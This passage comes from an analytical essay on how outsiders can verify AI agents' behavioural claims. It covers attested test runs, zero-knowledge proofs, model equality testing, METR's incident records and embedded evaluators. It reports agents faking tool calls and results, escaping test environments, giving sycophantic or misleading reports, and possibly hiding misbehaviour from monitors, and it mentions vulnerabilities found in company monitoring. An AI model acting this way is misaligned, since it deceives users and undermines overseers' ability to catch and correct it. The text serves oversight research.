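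*The Open Box Fallacy* (2026) objects that understanding a system's internals does not by itself settle whether to deploy it, since people already make good use of systems they only partly understand. Seth and Sankarapu respond to a similar argument about aircraft and medical devices. They say engineers know how those tend to fail and within what limits they operate, but don't yet know this about the most capable AI. Both points seem right, and the second matters more as an agent gets more freedom to act. For example, a refund agent with one payment tool and a spending limit is closer to a medical device than to an agent that can run any command on a company's computers.

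Seth and Sankarapu would revise their position if, within two or three years, evaluators routinely caught hidden objectives before release without internal evidence, or if probes and patching proved no better than well-designed behavioural tests at telling aligned models from sophisticated misaligned ones. Both conditions are sensible, but the first is difficult to apply because evaluators can't count the hidden objectives they miss.

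Seth and Sankarapu reasonably concede that behavioural tests are often adequate for narrower claims, but Liu's argument applies to narrow claims too. For example, "The agent never announces a refund that was not issued" is a very narrow claim, yet the careless version of the agent would still pass every test that lacked a pending payment.

Narrow claims are easier to support because their bridge assumptions are easier to check. The payment provider can list every reply its system gives, the harness can block some announcements, and the shop can compare live messages with the ledger and correct a mistake within a day. Claims about hidden objectives are harder to support because there is no similar list of the situations in which a model might act on one, and no ledger that would record the model doing so.

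## How outsiders can verify a behavioural claim

Suppose the vendor ran the time-out test itself and sends the shop a report with the corrected rate of 2.3%. Before relying on that figure, the shop needs to know whether the vendor ran the test as reported, whether the tested system is the one now serving customers, and whether others can reproduce the result. Computer scientists have built tools for checking the first two. Reproducing the result depends mostly on how much access the vendor gives.

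### Attested test runs

The simplest way to confirm a test is to have an outsider run it. The vendor may refuse because this would expose its model and prompt, while the outsider may not want the vendor to see the test cases and train on them. A trusted execution environment lets both keep their secrets. It is a protected area of a processor whose contents even the machine's owner can't normally read or change. An attested run works like this:

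1. The processor loads an agreed test program and signs a statement containing the program's hash.
2. The vendor and the tester check the statement. The vendor then sends in the encrypted agent, and the tester sends in the encrypted scenarios.
3. The program runs the agent on the scenarios and calculates the score.
4. The processor signs the score together with the hashes of the agent, the scenarios and the program, using a key that the chip's manufacturer vouches for.
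5. The shop checks the signature and compares the hashes with the ones it expected.

Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025) built a prototype for *Attestable Audits* and used it to run standard benchmarks on Llama 3.1. The main difficulties are getting suitable hardware and doing the engineering needed to fit a whole agent inside it. The payment provider's test system would normally run somewhere else, so the signed statement could cover the replies the agent received but not who sent them.

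The shop also has to trust the chip. In 2025, the TEE.fail attack extracted signing keys from Intel and AMD server processors using equipment that cost less than $1,000. The attack requires physical access, which a vendor has if it owns the server. A vendor with such a key could sign a result for a run that never happened, so it would be better to run the test on a machine that neither side owns.

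A genuine attestation can still mislead if the vendor chooses which one to publish. Suppose an agent's true failure rate is 2.3% and the vendor runs a test of 200 time-outs 20 times. There is about a two-in-three chance that at least one test will show no more than one failure, a rate of 0.5% or less. The vendor could publish that test and withhold the rest. To prevent this, the tester can keep count of the runs, or draw new scenarios after the vendor has committed to a version.

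### Cryptographic proof of a score

A cryptographic proof removes the need to trust the chip. The vendor publishes a commitment to the model's weights, a short value that fixes the weights without revealing them. After running the test, the vendor generates a proof that those weights produce the outputs from the test inputs, and that the outputs give the stated score. Anyone can check the proof without seeing the weights. *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (South, Camuto and colleagues, 2024) describes such a scheme.

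To produce a proof, the vendor first has to turn the statement into equations. Gabbay (2026), in *Cryptographic certificates of validity for trustworthy AI*, shows how to do this for rules about an agent's actions. Each condition becomes an expression that equals 0 if the condition holds and is positive if it doesn't:

- "*a* equals *b*" becomes (*a* − *b*)²
- "*P* and *Q*" becomes the sum of their expressions
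- "*P* or *Q*" becomes the product of their expressions

Suppose the refund agent is about to announce a refund of *a* dollars on order *i*, and the ledger entry shows *b* dollars on order *j*. The rule that the two must match can be written as (*a* − *b*)² + (*i* − *j*)² = 0. If the message and the ledger both show $40 on order 7, the expression equals 0. If the ledger instead shows $0 for that order, the expression equals 1,600, and the agent can't produce a valid proof.

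Gabbay wants agents to attach such proofs to selected actions before they take effect. This would be a strong safeguard for the refund agent, but it checks single actions and doesn't measure how often the agent fails. Gabbay also points out that a proof cannot show that the rule is right. In this example, software has to read the amount and order number from the agent's message, which it can't do if the message only says "you're all set".

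Proving the computation of a whole language model takes a long time. In *zkLLM* (2024), Sun, Li and Zhang needed up to 15 minutes to prove one inference by a model with 13 billion parameters. At that speed, one proof for each of the 3,000 time-outs would take about 750 hours. Proofs for the refund agent would take longer, because it calls its model several times per conversation and that model is probably much larger. If a judge model scored the transcripts, the vendor would have to prove the judge's computation as well. Even with much faster methods, spot checks on a few transcripts seem more realistic than a proof of the full score.

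Attestation and proof show only that a particular computation ran. A time-out test that omits pending payments, or a test with a bad rubric, would produce an equally valid signature or proof.

### Comparing the live system with the tested one

Model equality testing uses statistics to check whether two sets of replies could have come from the same model. The shop could use it as follows:

1. During the test, the tester sends 25 fixed prompts to the agent and stores ten replies to each.
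2. Later, the shop sends the same prompts to the live agent with the same settings and collects ten replies to each.
3. Software calculates how similar the replies are within each set and between the two sets.
4. The software shuffles the replies to each prompt between the sets many times and repeats the calculation, which shows how large a difference chance alone would produce.

A common statistic is the squared maximum mean discrepancy:

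*D* = average similarity within the tested set + average similarity within the live set − 2 × average similarity between the sets

If the three averages are 0.62, 0.60 and 0.55, *D* is 0.12. If only 12 of 1,000 shuffles give a value that large, the shop has good evidence that something has changed.

Gao, Liang and Guestrin introduced this approach in *Model Equality Testing* (2024). With an average of ten replies per prompt, their test had a median power of 77.4% against various alterations to a model. They then tested 31 commercial endpoints offering Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024, and 11 gave replies that differed statistically from those of Meta's released weights.

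The 250 requests cost very little, and the method needs no cooperation from the vendor once the shop has a trustworthy reference set. Anyone can generate that set for an open-weight model. For a closed model, someone has to collect the replies while the tested version is still available, so the shop should arrange this as part of the original test.

A detected difference may be harmless. For example, the provider may have compressed the weights to save money without affecting how the agent reports refunds. Finding no difference is weak evidence if the prompts miss the situation that matters. In the pending-payment example, the test couldn't tell the careful version from the careless one unless one of the 25 prompts led to a pending payment. A dishonest vendor could also recognise the fixed prompts and send them to the old version. The shop can make this harder by collecting replies to many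 more prompts than it needs and using each prompt only once.

An agent can change even when its model's weights stay the same. If the vendor changed the prompt or a tool, or removed a ledger check from the harness, a comparison through the model provider's own interface would not reveal the change, and a proof about the weights would still be valid.

The shop should therefore send its comparison prompts through the customer chat, using test accounts with fixed order histories. If the vendor runs the live service on attested hardware, it can also include the agent's prompt, tool definitions and permissions in the signed hash. If the hash then changed, the shop would know to consider a retest, but it wouldn't know whether the change was for the worse.

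### Repeating the result

To repeat the time-out test, a second tester needs the rubric, the settings, the judge's error rates and a description of how the first tester drew the scenarios. Drawing new scenarios by the same method is usually better than reusing the old ones, because the vendor may have tuned the agent to those. Even if people check every transcript, the results of two tests of 3,000 time-outs on an agent with a true rate of 2.3% will differ by up to about 0.8 percentage points in 95% of cases.

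What an evaluator can conclude also depends on access:

| Access | What the evaluator can find out | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Public interface | How often the version on sale shows a behaviour in the evaluator's own scenarios | How the vendor's unreleased versions behave, and when it changes the live one |
| Transcripts | What the agent did in those conversations | What it would do in other situations, and whether any transcripts are missing |
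| Internal checkpoints | During which stage of training a behaviour appeared or grew | How the model behaves with a customer's prompt and tools |
| Weights | Whether a result holds on a copy nobody can alter, and how activations relate to behaviour | How the vendor's harness changes that behaviour |

Researchers needed checkpoints to find that OLMo 3 became more sycophantic in its last stage of training. But an evaluator who had the refund agent's weights without its harness would know less about its false refund announcements than one who could use the shop's chat.

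Seth and Sankarapu define an audit gap as the difference between the access that governance rules implicitly assume and the access that independent verifiers can routinely get. For California's SB-53, a law on the most advanced models, they judge that verifiers can't close the gap with the tools they now use at scale. The paper's ratings rely on voluntary agreements from 2024 and 2025 and leave out special arrangements, so they don't reflect the deeper access that some developers have granted since.

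Outsiders can repeat a test only if someone has described it. For the 2025 AI Agent Index, published in early 2026, Staufer, Feng and colleagues collected public information on 30 prominent agents and wrote to their developers. They found no published internal safety results for 25 of the agents and no documented third-party testing for 23. Some of those developers may have run tests without publishing them. The figures are for 2025 and may have improved since, but they suggest that a typical buyer would have had nothing to check.

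### Completed outside assessments

Some outside assessments have covered sycophancy and false reporting. In the summer of 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI tested each other's models, all of which are now old. Anthropic reported that all of them except OpenAI's o3 struggled with sycophancy to some degree. The two companies are competitors and had an interest in the result, although Anthropic's finding also reflected badly on its own models.

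Smyth and colleagues studied newer models and found that about 55% of file reviews ended in a misleading report. They needed no access to weights or training data, because they supplied the files and could check which ones each agent had opened.

Other assessments need more access. METR had to read the agents' transcripts to find the faked tool calls in the Hugging Face break-in. But a single incident isn't enough to estimate how often the same models fake tool calls in ordinary work.

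METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* had a wider scope, assessing the risk from misaligned agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the raw reasoning that users don't see. The report is valuable, but buyers can't get a product's rate of sycophancy or false reporting from it.

Outsiders have also tested the systems that are supposed to catch bad behaviour. According to METR, one of its staff spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal agent monitoring and security systems in early 2026 and found several new vulnerabilities. One person from METR and one from Redwood Research later spent three weeks testing OpenAI's monitoring and also found new vulnerabilities. These results make it harder to rely on a developer's statement that its monitoring has found no problems.

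### METR's record of incidents

METR also collects cases in which agents misbehaved in practice. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* put the number at 44 in July 2026. The cases included agents acting against their users' intentions, breaking out of test environments or faking results. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* classifies 25 incidents as involving both overreach and deception. In five, the agent took active steps that could have fooled the user even on closer review.

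No agent in the documented incidents took effective steps to disable monitoring or erase evidence from its logs, and METR concludes that routine monitoring could have caught all of the incidents. But an agent that erased the evidence would be much less likely to end up in the collection, so the record could understate the most serious kind of misbehaviour. In October, METR warned that AI systems could start covering up misbehaviour, and urged developers to protect the tools that record agents' actions, treating them as critical security infrastructure.

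The collection can't show how often these incidents happen either, because nobody has counted the agent runs they came from. Forty-four incidents would be alarming in 1,000 runs but remarkably few in a billion. A developer that searches its logs carefully will also report more incidents than one that doesn't.

On 28 July 2026, METR proposed that outside researchers investigate the causes of serious incidents. According to The Decoder, companies would track incidents systematically, and independent researchers would lead or review investigations of the worst ones. The researchers would need broad access, including permission to run the models involved and analyse their training data.

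An investigator can establish from transcripts alone that an agent faked a result. To test what caused it and how often it happens, the investigator can run the same model again with a clearer instruction or without the pressure it was under. It therefore seems reasonable to ask vendors to keep old versions available. For example, a shop that found 30 false refund announcements in its chat records would need the old version to learn whether the harness or the model was at fault.

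### Evaluators inside the company

Outside evaluators have usually tested a finished model shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught problems like the Hugging Face break-in, which arose much earlier in development. Many risks also depend on how the company uses and monitors a model internally. The paper proposes embedding evaluators in the company with roughly the access employees have.

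GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends that embedded assessments cover at least the monitoring of internal agents, the security controls and permissions on those agents, and the alignment of the models. Evaluators would work continuously, publish detailed reports at least every quarter, and have a clear way to escalate urgent concerns.

Anthropic and OpenAI have since begun such arrangements, on different terms. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a METR team had started to receive employee-like access and would publish its risk assessments. OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors on 16 November. One of them, Apollo Research, will place six people at OpenAI for four months with limited access. They will study whether models try to undermine their own alignment or that of their successors, according to Apollo's *A Pilot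 Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026).

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes OpenAI's choice of assessors but argues that the agreements give them less than the employee-level access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged in September. Apollo also mentions scoped access, which supports this argument. A limited investigation can still be useful if readers know its limits, and OpenAI has agreed to let Apollo describe them publicly.

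### Who may publish, who pays and who chooses the tests

A developer's right to veto publication can distort the public record even if the developer never uses it, because readers can't tell how many reviews were blocked. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclose in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted their review for METR. Anthropic made no redactions, and its feedback didn't change their conclusions. But their only evidence was Anthropic's own internal report, so they could check its reasoning but not its facts.

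METR agreed to that review before Anthropic announced the new access, and it expects different terms in future. *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026), a Japanese news report, reports that the embedded team has six people and that Anthropic cannot veto publication of the team's risk analysis.

Developers have real reasons to limit what outsiders see and publish. Anthropic argues that some safety information could help malicious actors, and that other details, such as computing power and training, are commercially sensitive. Evaluators can also be a security risk. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its keys for using public models and had later probed its systems, though it believes they reached no sensitive information. These are good reasons to withhold model weights or a description of an unpatched weakness, but much weaker reasons to withhold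 a failure rate, which is of little use to an attacker.

Letting a few trusted evaluators see confidential evidence and publish their conclusions is a compromise that still requires the public to trust their judgement. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, worries that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" is premature, because companies rarely make structured claims that anyone could cleanly verify or refute. Methods for measuring the risk of losing control of AI are also unsettled. As a partial remedy, Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that evaluators try to verify or falsify a developer's specific safety claims and publish the results. This would make the conclusions easier to check, provided evaluators can challenge claims that are too easy to meet.

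Financial ties threaten an evaluator's independence. Anthropic says evaluators should not own equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. Its list of evaluators includes the consulting company Accenture, which is far too large to depend on Anthropic but has partnered with it since 2025 to sell services built on Claude. A harsh finding could hurt that business. METR, a nonprofit, raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026, so it should be better able to resist pressure from a single developer, depending on who its donors are.

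*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) concludes that it is not. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges argues that the independence rules for accountants would probably disqualify METR, that it has too few staff, and that Anthropic can withdraw METR's access at any time. The last objection seems the most serious. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors that regulators place in banks, but a bank can't remove its supervisors. A fixed-term contract would help, and a legal right of access would help more. Social ties are harder to remove in such a small field, which is a good reason to have several evaluators check the same claim.

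The refund vendor is in a similar position on a smaller scale, because it can choose its certifier and decide which results to publish. The shop can measure false refund announcements without on-site access to the vendor, but it needs test accounts on the live agent, access to the payment provider's test system, notice of changes, and the right to hire its own tester and share the results with other customers. The shop should negotiate these terms before it signs, while the vendor still wants the sale.
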